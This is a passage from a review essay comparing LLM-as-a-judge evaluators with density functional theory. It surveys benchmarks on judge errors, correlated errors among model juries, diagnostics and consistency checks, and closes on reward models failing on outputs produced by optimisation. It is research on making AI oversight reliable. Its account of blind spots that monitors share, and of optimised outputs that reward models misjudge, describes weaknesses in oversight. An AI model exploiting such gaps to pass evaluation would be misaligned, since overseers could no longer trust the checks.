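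The judge fails because it isn't given the passages, much as a local functional misses long-range dispersion because of its form. The same answer could be right for one set of passages and wrong for another, and a judge given only the answer can't determine which set the system had. A better model may have more general knowledge of building costs, but it would still lack the passages.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on seven public datasets by changing only what each judge saw. In one dataset, RAGTruth, people had marked the errors in answers based on retrieved passages. The researchers scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of real errors that a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the passages, and a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with them.

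On another dataset, LLM-AggreFact, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the source and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and on error-free ones, so guessing would give 50 percent. Access to the source raised scores by about 20 points, while the judges differed from each other by only about two, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

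The judges found 98 percent as many errors when given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source as when given all of it. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors they found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

On news summaries, a judge given a correct reference summary but no article did no better than a judge given neither. Adding the reference alongside the article removed 82 percent of the precision gained from the article. An article can have many good summaries, so the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

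Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict their results from the work of W. Ross Ashby, who studied how devices such as thermostats keep a quantity within bounds. They wrote down 83 specific claims in advance and tested 81 of them. Fifty results went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the numerical target. The theory of delocalization error also predicts the size of errors poorly, but it predicts their direction much better.

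### Specialist and cultural knowledge

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compares an LLM judge with specialists who chose the better of two outputs. The judge agreed with the specialists 60 percent of the time on mental health and 64 percent on dietetics. The specialists agreed with each other only 72 and 75 percent of the time, which is 12 and 11 points higher. Telling the judge to take the role of an expert raised overall agreement by 4 points, but agreement on the clarity of the mental health outputs fell from 70 to 40 percent.

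*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An LLM judge's grades differed substantially from the assessments of the examining committee, made up of experienced members of the Chamber and judges. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* also marked legal answers, but it agreed with people 88 percent of the time. Having an official answer to each question may affect agreement more than the subject does.

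*JuICE* covers one kind of specialist knowledge in more detail, that of people who have lived in a country for much of their lives. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 responses, which included stories and practical advice. Two LLM judges searched the same responses. The final set contains the 7,470 errors that everyone who checked them agreed on.

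The study calls errors "thin" if they are easy to verify, such as a wrong fact or a grammatical mistake, and "thick" if they take more interpretation. For example, a story set in Bangladesh might place a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. This is a thick error because the story feels wrong to those readers even though nothing in it is false.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of the errors, and 46 percent of the passages it flagged were real errors. Its F1 was 0.51. No judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that the human annotators had spotted. Thick errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors people found, compared with 39.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0 percent for GPT-5.1. The models' lower shares could just mean that they find more thin errors, but the study's tests of judges also indicated that models miss thick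 ones. Judges found more thick errors when their instructions described the categories and gave examples, so they may miss some of these errors because they do not check for them unless prompted.

### Whether a research plan is sound

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can tell if a proposed experiment would test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers were reasonably confident and largely agreed about the work's soundness. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, but not its results. The final set has 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

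With ordinary instructions, twelve models approved an average of 74.0 percent of the unsound proposals. Ho and colleagues then told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. That average fell to 19.9 percent, but the average for sound proposals also fell, from 91.8 to 36.2 percent. The table gives the results for four of the models, along with the average of each model's success rates on sound and unsound proposals. Random guessing would give an average of 50 percent.

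| Model | Ordinary: unsound rejected | Ordinary: sound accepted | Average | Harsh: unsound rejected | Harsh: sound accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 75% | 70% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 97% | 63% | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 96% | 61% | 89% | 36% | 63% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 2% | 99% | 51% | 39% | 76% | 58% |
| Mean of all 12 models | 26% | 92% | 59% | 80% | 36% | 58% |

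Across the twelve models, the harsher instructions changed how often the judges approved proposals but did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The 74 percent figure therefore reflects both a lenient threshold and weak discrimination. Developers can adjust the threshold, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate, but the weak discrimination remains at any threshold. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the harsher instructions, so it would look perfect in a report that gave only the rate of wrong approvals.

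The reviewers had seen the full papers, so the experiments' results may have influenced their opinion of the plans. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers labelled 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Of these, the models approved 64.8 percent of the proposals the researchers labelled unsound and 65.3 percent of those the reviewers labelled unsound. The published scores imply that the two sets of labels agreed on about 80 percent of the 327 proposals. With sound and unsound proposals weighted equally, the models matched the researchers' labels about 63 percent of the time on average.

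Ho and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. The models did no better on papers from 2026 alone, which makes it unlikely that memory of published papers affected the results much. A system that searched the scientific literature before judging still approved 66 percent of unsound proposals at its best setting. Larger models were not reliably stricter either. In the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 2 billion parameters rejected 31 percent of unsound proposals, while the one with 35 billion rejected 19 percent.

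In another test, Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and changed them so that the experiments clearly did not match the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77 percent to 1 percent. It can therefore recognise an unsound plan if the flaw is severe enough, and most of the errors involve subtler flaws. All twelve models are older than the best current ones, which may do better.

### Choosing between research proposals

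Even experts find it hard to say which of two reasonable research proposals is more worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for this judgment in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

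At first, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores matched another's only 53 percent of the time. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49 percent when Baig and colleagues compared the revised scores with those of the other pair. Agreement reached 68 percent only among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. It was 59 percent among strong-confidence judgments from before the discussion, but each group had only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. Limiting the comparison to confident judgments seems to have contributed at least as much to the higher agreement as the discussion did.

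For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. Like chemists' reference sets, the benchmark largely leaves out the cases that are hardest for the reference method, which here is expert judgment.

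The models scored between 41 and 60 percent, with Claude Fable 5 the best. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so most models were statistically no different from chance. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent as it reasoned more before answering. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI does not seem to have improved this kind of judgment much.

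Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the benchmark's 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same prompt. That is well below chance, so the model was probably relying on a feature that favored the wrong proposal. Baig and colleagues suspect that this feature was how well a proposal answered the prompt. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on this, but models often gave it as a reason for their choice. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. This experiment supports their explanation because it changed the suspected cause directly, though 18 pairs are very few.

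A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* could discuss their judgments but the models could not. A coauthor accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter thought that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

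A deeper limitation of *TASTE* is that it measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Other studies measure research taste differently. *TastyBench* uses how often other papers cite a piece of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures results directly by having models design a series of experiments on eight machine-learning problems, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score. The models that did poorly on *TASTE* were different ones, and their task was to compare proposals rather than design experiments. Even so, "research judgment" is too broad a label for a regime, since models can be better than experts at one part of it and near chance at another.

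Software maintainers produce expert labels in their everyday work when they decide whether to merge each proposed change. They consider things that automated tests may not cover, such as whether other people can understand the code. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Researchers could compare AI reviewers' judgments with maintainers' decisions and look for kinds of changes that pass every test but that maintainers reject.

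### Which regimes have a variable

As with bond length in chemistry, a regime is easier to test if it has a variable that researchers can increase while knowing what the correct verdict should be. The studies above suggest seven candidate regimes, some of which have such a variable:

| Candidate regime | Typical error | Possible variable | Correct verdict as it increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing | Errors go unnoticed | Share of the relevant passages withheld | Stays the same |
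| Incomplete answers | Marked too strictly | Number of required details left out | Follows the marking scheme |
| Problems the judge cannot solve | Wrong answers accepted | Difficulty of the problem | Known if a program can check the answer |
| Unsound research plans | Too many approved | Severity of the flaw | Known only for very small and very severe flaws |
| Proposals for the same prompt | Better answers to the prompt overrated | How directly a fixed plan answers the prompt | Stays the same under the instructions |
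| Cultural errors | Thick errors missed | None yet, only an order from thin to thick | Not applicable |
| Specialist fields | Varies | None | Not applicable |

Only the first of these has good evidence from experiments that varied the amount. Kumar and colleagues changed how much of the source the judge saw, and the result depended mostly on whether the relevant part was included. The result may therefore change suddenly as the judge sees more of the source. In the second-floor example, it depends on whether the judge sees the passage that gives the price.

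The prompt regime looks most like fractional charge. Researchers could rewrite one research plan's introduction to answer the prompt more and more directly, without changing the experiments. Under the instructions in *TASTE*, the score should barely change. Baig and colleagues have so far compared judgments only with and without the prompt, which gives two points on the curve.

Stretching a bond makes the functional's error larger, but making a flaw more severe makes the judge's error disappear. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all the plans with severe mismatches, so a test that used only extreme cases would have given it an excellent result. Researchers would also need intermediate cases. They could create these with data leakage, in which some of the examples used to test a model also appear in its training data, by varying the share of leaked examples from zero to 100 percent. Experts would still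 have to decide how much leakage makes a plan unsound, but a judge's approval should never rise as the share increases.

Cultural errors can be ranked but not measured on a scale. Replacing a tea stall with a coffee shop differs from getting a date wrong in several ways at once, and there is no obvious halfway point between the two errors. The categories are also uncertain, because a language model assigned most of them and its labels agreed only moderately with people's on a sample. The contrast between the two legal studies suggests that specialist fields are just labels.

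So far, there is little reason to expect that a judge's leniency on research plans predicts its leniency on stories. Judges accept things they should reject in several of these regimes, which might have a common cause, like the one chemists looked for behind low barriers and small band gaps. If that cause were a general tendency to approve whatever has no obvious fault, the most lenient judges in one regime should also be the most lenient in others. The three models tested in both *SoundnessBench* and *JuICE* don't fit this pattern. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 51 percent of the unsound research plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 20 percent. But GPT-5.4-mini found only 23 percent of the errors in *JuICE*, compared with 55 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Three models are too few to be conclusive, and *JuICE* may favour the Gemini models because an earlier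 Gemini model helped to find the errors.

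## Detecting errors without reference answers

Collecting a reference value for every case would defeat the purpose of a method meant to save work, so chemists and AI developers also look for signs of error that need no reference. They compare the results of several methods or judges, compute diagnostics for known problems, and check whether results contradict each other. These checks catch many errors but often miss those that several methods or judges share.

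### Error bars from an ensemble of functionals

Chemists who doubt a DFT result often repeat the calculation with another functional. Mortensen, Kaasbjerg and colleagues, in *Bayesian Error Estimation in Density Functional Theory*, turned this habit into a systematic method. They wrote a gradient-corrected functional with three adjustable parameters and fitted it to the measured binding energies of 20 molecules and 11 solids. Instead of keeping only the best fit, they kept a whole ensemble of functionals, with probabilities

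$$P(\theta) \propto e^{-C(\theta)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{2\,C_{min}}{3}$$

$\theta$ stands for the three parameters, $C$ is half the sum of the squared errors on the fitted data, and $C_{min}$ is its value for the best fit. With this choice of $T$, each parameter adds $C_{min}/3$ to $C$ on average, so the average member of the ensemble has twice the $C$ of the best fit. A formula that fits the data badly therefore has a wide ensemble. The error bar on any result is the spread of the ensemble's predictions. Calculating the error bar takes little extra computation, because the program finds the density once and evaluates all the functionals on it.

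The size of the error bars can indicate where DFT is reliable. For copper, the error bar is 0.5 electronvolts on the energy that holds the crystal together but only 0.004 electronvolts on the energy difference between two crystal structures. The smaller error bar fits with experience, since DFT predicts the right structure for almost all metals. For carbon monoxide on a copper surface, the error bar was too wide to determine which site the molecule prefers, and DFT does predict the wrong site on several metals.

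Mortensen and colleagues warned that their error bars would be unrealistic for dispersion. No gradient-corrected functional predicts any attraction between well-separated atoms, so every functional in the ensemble predicts zero attraction and the error bar is zero too.

Later ensembles, known as BEEF (Bayesian error estimation functionals), sometimes include a dispersion term. But *GPAW* (2023), which describes a DFT program that offers them, warns of the same problem with oxide band gaps if every functional in the ensemble is gradient-corrected. *Uncertainty quantification in first-principles predictions of phonon properties and lattice thermal conductivity* (2020) also notes that the BEEF-vdW ensemble is not guaranteed to suit properties it was not fitted to.

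Pernot (2016), in *The parameters uncertainty inflation fallacy*, identifies a more general weakness. For small changes in the parameters, the error bar $u$ on a result $x$ is given by

$$u^2(x) = J(x)^T\, V\, J(x)$$

where $V$ describes the spread of the parameters and $J(x)$ is how strongly the result responds to them. The actual error at $x$ does not appear in the formula. The bars are wide where the result is sensitive to the parameters, whether or not it is wrong there. For example, chemists often correct calculated vibrational frequencies by multiplying them all by one fitted number. If the uncertainty is attached to that number, the error bars have to grow in proportion to the frequency, even if the real errors follow another pattern.

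*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) tests the error bars predicted for 257 heats of formation calculated with the functional mBEEF. It divides each error by its predicted error bar. The variance of this ratio should be 1, and over the whole set it was 1.28, which is acceptable given the size of the set. But when the cases were grouped by the width of their bars, the variance ranged from 0.5 to 3, so typical errors were about 1.7 times as large as the bars in some groups and 0.7 times as large in others. The bars were about right on average but did not reliably show which results to distrust.

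### How many votes a jury of judges is worth

AI developers sometimes have several models judge the same output and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a jury of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

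The value of such a jury depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose that each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the correlation between any two judges is $\phi$. The average of their errors then has variance

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\phi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\phi\big]$$

With $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

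$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the nine judges, which made them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The jury was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. In a simulation, a jury of independent judges with similar error rates was right about 94 percent of the time. On two other datasets, the jury did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

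Disagreement among the judges was still a useful warning. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and wrong on 29 of these, or 9 percent. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time. Reviewing every pair on which the judges disagreed would find about 90 percent of the jury's errors, but would mean checking two thirds of the pairs. If the nine judges had made errors independently, they would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In about half of the cases where all nine were wrong, they reported a contradiction where the annotators did not, so the shared errors had a common direction.

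Kohli needed the annotators' labels to calculate $\phi$. A developer without reference answers can count how often the judges agree, but cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from shared errors.

### Judges with a different design

Judges that work differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, whereas LLM judges can reason before answering. The comparison covered 5,003 judgments, each applying one criterion to an essay, a conversation or another text.

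Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how much agreement to expect if errors were independent, they measured how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and the same human label. This baseline, which already allows for shared habits such as marking too strictly, was 50.3 percent. The LLM judges repeated 86.5 percent of the Decider's most confident errors, against a baseline of 47.9 percent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's most confident errors.

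However, some of these errors may be reasonable answers. Six of the seven datasets had several human raters, who disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 cases from those datasets. The 96 percent figure is therefore stronger evidence that the judges respond alike than that they are all wrong.

Combining the judges did little to improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepts Jev's confident verdicts and passes the rest to an LLM judge. With the three original LLM judges, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the ideal confidence threshold. Taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best one. The main advantage of these systems was their lower cost.

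On a dataset of essays by English learners, 36 percent of the human labels were at the top two levels. Neither Jev nor any of the LLM judges put more than about 4 percent of their judgments there. Jev, Luna and DeepSeek each matched the human label 13 to 15 percent of the time, mostly because they marked too low. The Decider matched it 47 percent of the time, or 51 percent when asked differently, which is about how often one rater matched the others. Rounding explains part of the gap, because nearly half of the labels were halfway between two levels and had been rounded up.

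Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why the Decider did so much better. Without the human labels, a developer would have seen several judges agreeing on low marks and one giving higher marks, and would probably have discarded the best judge.

### Shared errors in more capable models

Two large studies found that more capable models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

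*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Errors were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. Wrong answer keys could be part of the cause. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be correct answers marked wrong, and good models will give the same correct answers.

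The similarity affects how judges rank other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overrated less accurate models because the wrong answers they shared with that model counted as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than the one that supplied it. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and Llama scored 51 percent.

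Choosing judges from different companies is a common remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. They define false agreement as two models both accepting a false claim. If the models accept a fraction $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

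Suppose that two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, and that the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15 percent lowers it to 6.8 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlation and false agreement between pairs of models, drawn from 15 open-weight models, using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement was similar, at 9.8 and 8.9 percent. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher between families than within them. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer would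 learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

### Diagnostics for density functionals

Chemists also have diagnostics for particular causes of error. For charge-transfer excitations, the correction to the orbital energies vanishes when the filled and empty orbitals do not overlap. A measure called Λ therefore calculates how much they overlap:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\sum_{ia} w_{ia}\, O_{ia}}{\sum_{ia} w_{ia}}, \qquad O_{ia} = \int |\varphi_i(\mathbf{r})|\,|\varphi_a(\mathbf{r})|\, d\mathbf{r}$$

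An excitation can combine several moves of an electron from a filled orbital $i$ to an empty orbital $a$, and $w_{ia}$ is the weight of each move. Λ ranges from 0 for no overlap between the orbitals to 1 for complete overlap. *Density Functional Theory for Electronic Excited States* (2022) reports that an early benchmark found Λ values of 0.45 to 0.89 for ordinary local excitations and suggested distrusting results with Λ below about 0.3 to 0.4, depending on the functional.

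*Optimal transport distances to characterise electronic excitations* (2023) notes that this benchmark covered 59 excitations in 11 molecules, and that charge-transfer excitations had Λ values across almost the whole range. Λ is therefore a guide to the likely size of the error, but not to the type of excitation.

Λ also misses some errors. Oligoacenes, which are molecules made of benzene rings joined in a row, have two low-energy excitations called Lₐ and L_b. *Optoelectronic and Excitonic Properties of Oligoacenes* (2010) reports Λ values well above 0.3 for both, with some close to 0.9. Λ wrongly indicated that DFT would describe Lₐ better than L_b. The excitations rearrange charge within the molecule without moving it far, but describing them accurately still requires full Hartree–Fock exchange at long range.

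Other diagnostics help identify molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons compete. A popular one, T₁, measures how much a coupled-cluster calculation relies on moving single electrons into empty orbitals. For molecules made of light elements, chemists usually treat a value above 0.02 as a warning. Because T₁ requires a coupled-cluster calculation, it is more useful for checking reference values than DFT results.

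T₁ can fail completely on stretched H₂. In the simplest description, with only two orbitals, the true state mixes two arrangements, one with both electrons in the lower orbital and one with both in the upper orbital. Symmetry rules out any contribution from moving only one electron, so T₁ is exactly zero however far apart the atoms are.

Spin contamination is another warning sign, but it can mislead. Programs check for it by reporting ⟨S²⟩, which should be 0 when all the electrons are paired and 0.75 when one is unpaired. In stretched H₂, making the two electrons share an orbital gives an ⟨S²⟩ of exactly 0, so there is no warning even though the energy is far too high. Putting the electrons on separate atoms gives a reasonable energy but raises ⟨S²⟩ to 1, far from the expected 0.

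### Comparing two densities with opposite errors

A functional can give a wrong energy because its formula is wrong or because it produces a wrong density. To find out whether the density matters, chemists evaluate the functional on two different densities and calculate the density sensitivity:

$$S = \big|E[n_{LDA}] - E[n_{HF}]\big|$$

The local approximation (LDA) spreads electrons out too much, while Hartree–Fock (HF) concentrates them too much. If the energy hardly changes between the two densities, an error in the density is unlikely to matter. *Analyzing density-driven errors* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 kcal/mol as a practical threshold for this change in small molecules. The threshold has to be higher for larger molecules, because the change grows with size. *Improving results by improving densities* recommends a lower threshold for weak interactions, where the energies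 are small.

When the sensitivity is high, using the Hartree–Fock density often reduces the error. For example, PBE makes the attraction between ammonia and chlorine monofluoride about 50 percent too strong, and using the Hartree–Fock density removes nearly all of this error. *Improving results by improving densities* explains why chemists should make the change only where the diagnostic indicates it. If the change improved five reactions out of 100 by 5 kcal/mol each but made the other 95 worse by 0.26 kcal/mol each, the average error would stay almost the same and would not show the large improvements.

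Comparing densities cannot reveal the known error in stretched H₂⁺, because the error is in the functional. Hartree–Fock gives the exact density for a single electron, but common functionals still give that density an energy that is far too low.

For reaction barriers, researchers disagree about why the Hartree–Fock density helps. Some argue that the density's error happens to cancel the functional's. Kim and colleagues consider the estimates behind this argument unreliable but acknowledge that the reason for the consistent improvement is an open question. In detailed calculations for at least two barriers, the wrong density caused only a small part of the error. High sensitivity can therefore be a good guide to when the correction will help without identifying the cause of the error.

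Disagreement is more informative in density sensitivity than in an ensemble of similar functionals, because density sensitivity compares two methods that err in opposite directions. Someone testing AI evaluators could similarly compare a judge that is usually too strict with one that is usually too lenient. If both accepted an answer, that would be better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement among three lenient judges. The tester would need a reference set to find out which way each judge errs, and the two could still share some other error.

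### Confidence and contradictions

A judge's confidence is the simplest signal to collect. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on six of the seven graded datasets, a randomly chosen right verdict by Jev had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 57 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the learners' essays, where Jev was least accurate, the figure was 49 percent, so confidence didn't help tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

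Checking confidence also tends to miss the same errors as checking agreement. On each graded dataset, the LLM judges repeated 81 to 93 percent of the errors that Jev made with the highest confidence, a larger share than of its less confident errors. A developer who accepts verdicts that are confident and unanimous will therefore accept many shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch did not ask the LLM judges how confident they were, so these results apply only to the scores that decision models return.

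Contradictions can prove that an error exists. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. In one pair, for example, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72 and the second is that it is larger. Each model judged the two claims separately, with four possible outcomes:

| Claims accepted | Verdicts | What is visible without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true one | Both right | No contradiction |
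| Only the false one | Both wrong | No contradiction |
| Both | One wrong | A contradiction |
| Neither | One wrong | A contradiction |

If two models each accept two claims that cannot both be true, they must have accepted the same false claim. The rate at which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is the minimum rate of false agreement.

The floor was calculated for three datasets of reading comprehension and film reviews, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. Depending on the dataset, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11 percent were false. Without the adjustment, contradictions exposed most of the shared errors, because many of those errors came from models that said yes to almost everything.

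The check weakens as models become more consistent. Gorbett and colleagues trained their probes on both claims in each pair, which taught them to avoid contradictions. On the same three datasets, the floor then caught only 5 to 39 percent of the shared errors. In many of the errors it missed, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Training a judge to be consistent could therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

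### Logical alarms

Disagreement between judges can prove that at least one of them falls short of a required accuracy. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one has made 15 or more errors and they cannot both be 90 percent accurate.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to questions with more possible answers. The method checks every way the questions could be divided by correct answer, and raises an alarm if no division would allow all the judges to meet the requirement. The alarm is never false if the calculation is right and the questions have correct answers, but it does not show which judge is at fault.

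The paper's own example does not seem to work, however. GPT-4 and the researchers who built a benchmark each judged 25 pairs of answers, choosing A, B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes from the counts that they can't both have been right more than half the time on every kind of verdict. But suppose A was really better in 7 pairs, B in 13, and 5 were ties. GPT-4 could then have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the researchers on 4, 13 and 3, consistent with the published counts. Both would have been right more than half the time on every kind, so there should have been no alarm. Comparison with other human votes indicates that both did fall short, but their disagreements alone do not prove it.

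A correct alarm can still be very insensitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 disagreed so rarely on the SEAHORSE summaries that their disagreements prove only that one of them had an error rate of at least 5.5 percent. Against the human labels, the LLM judges' error rates were about five times that.

Simple checks are more dependable for finding malfunctions than for showing whether a judge is wrong. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They found that some of the coach's answers were cut off, and that one judge reported hallucinations that no other judge reported. No dental expert has graded the answers, so it is unclear whether that judge was wrong or noticed something the others missed.

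### A detector of false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the shared errors that contradictions do not expose. They trained a classifier on both models' activations to rank the claims both had accepted by how likely they were to be false. With one type of probe, the classifier ranked a false claim above a true one 82 percent of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, and 64 percent of the time on datasets it had not seen. With the other type, the rate fell from 73 to 66 percent.

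The detector's performance varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. On film reviews, it still reached 83 percent without training on them. On a collection of simple factual statements, reviewing the top-ranked tenth of claims found 78 percent of the false agreements when the detector had trained on similar statements, but only 38 percent when it had not. On questions about common misconceptions, 40 percent of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 36 percent of claims picked at random.

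In 67 of 428 combinations of models and unseen datasets, the detector did worse than chance with the first type of probe. In those cases, the claims it ranked safest were more likely to be false. A developer would need labels from the new dataset to notice this.

A simpler method worked better on unfamiliar data. Ranking claims by how close either probe came to rejecting them scored 71 percent with one type of probe and 77 percent with the other, and it needed no examples of false agreement. This ranking is a form of confidence, and the probes still needed training on labelled claims. Using both models' activations was no better than using those of the better single model, so the detector had not picked up a special sign of shared error. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, scored 90 percent, which was better than the detector.

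### Errors that are consistent

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no amount of unlabelled data can close the gap left by the consistency floor without further assumptions. Suppose that two models both accept claim A and reject its opposite, B. They are both right if A is true and both wrong if B is true, but their verdicts are the same in either case, so the verdicts cannot distinguish the two. The same applies to a jury of any size.

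Consistency checks would not expose an LLM judge that always picks the longer of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers would expose a judge that always picks whichever comes first, but this judge picks the longer one in either order. It also gives the same verdict when run again, and other judges with the same bias agree with it.

Chemists face the same problem with the band gaps of solids. Two ways of calculating the gap agree on the same wrong value, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. For some other errors, theory gives chemists the right answer in a particular case. Testers of AI judges can similarly build cases with a known answer, such as a short correct solution and a long wrong one.

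Otherwise, developers need reference answers for some of the cases on which the judges agree. Many developers send only disagreements to human reviewers, so the reviewers never see errors that all the judges share.

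## Experiments that shift or optimise the outputs being judged

Unlike a molecule, a model in training changes in response to its scores. Testers could measure an evaluator's errors on the model's current outputs, but training may then produce outputs unlike those they tested. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model that predicts preferences well on its original data may do badly on the responses that optimisation produces, because some of these were rare or absent in that data.

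Chemistry has this problem too, though to a lesser extent. A DFT program searches for the electron density with the lowest computed energy, so it tends towards densities whose energy the functional underestimates, as happens with sodium and chlorine atoms that are far apart. However, the search starts again with each molecule, and chemists can use the straight-line condition to predict where it will go wrong. Changes to an AI model accumulate during training, and nobody has a comparable theory of where they lead.

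### Choosing the best of many candidates

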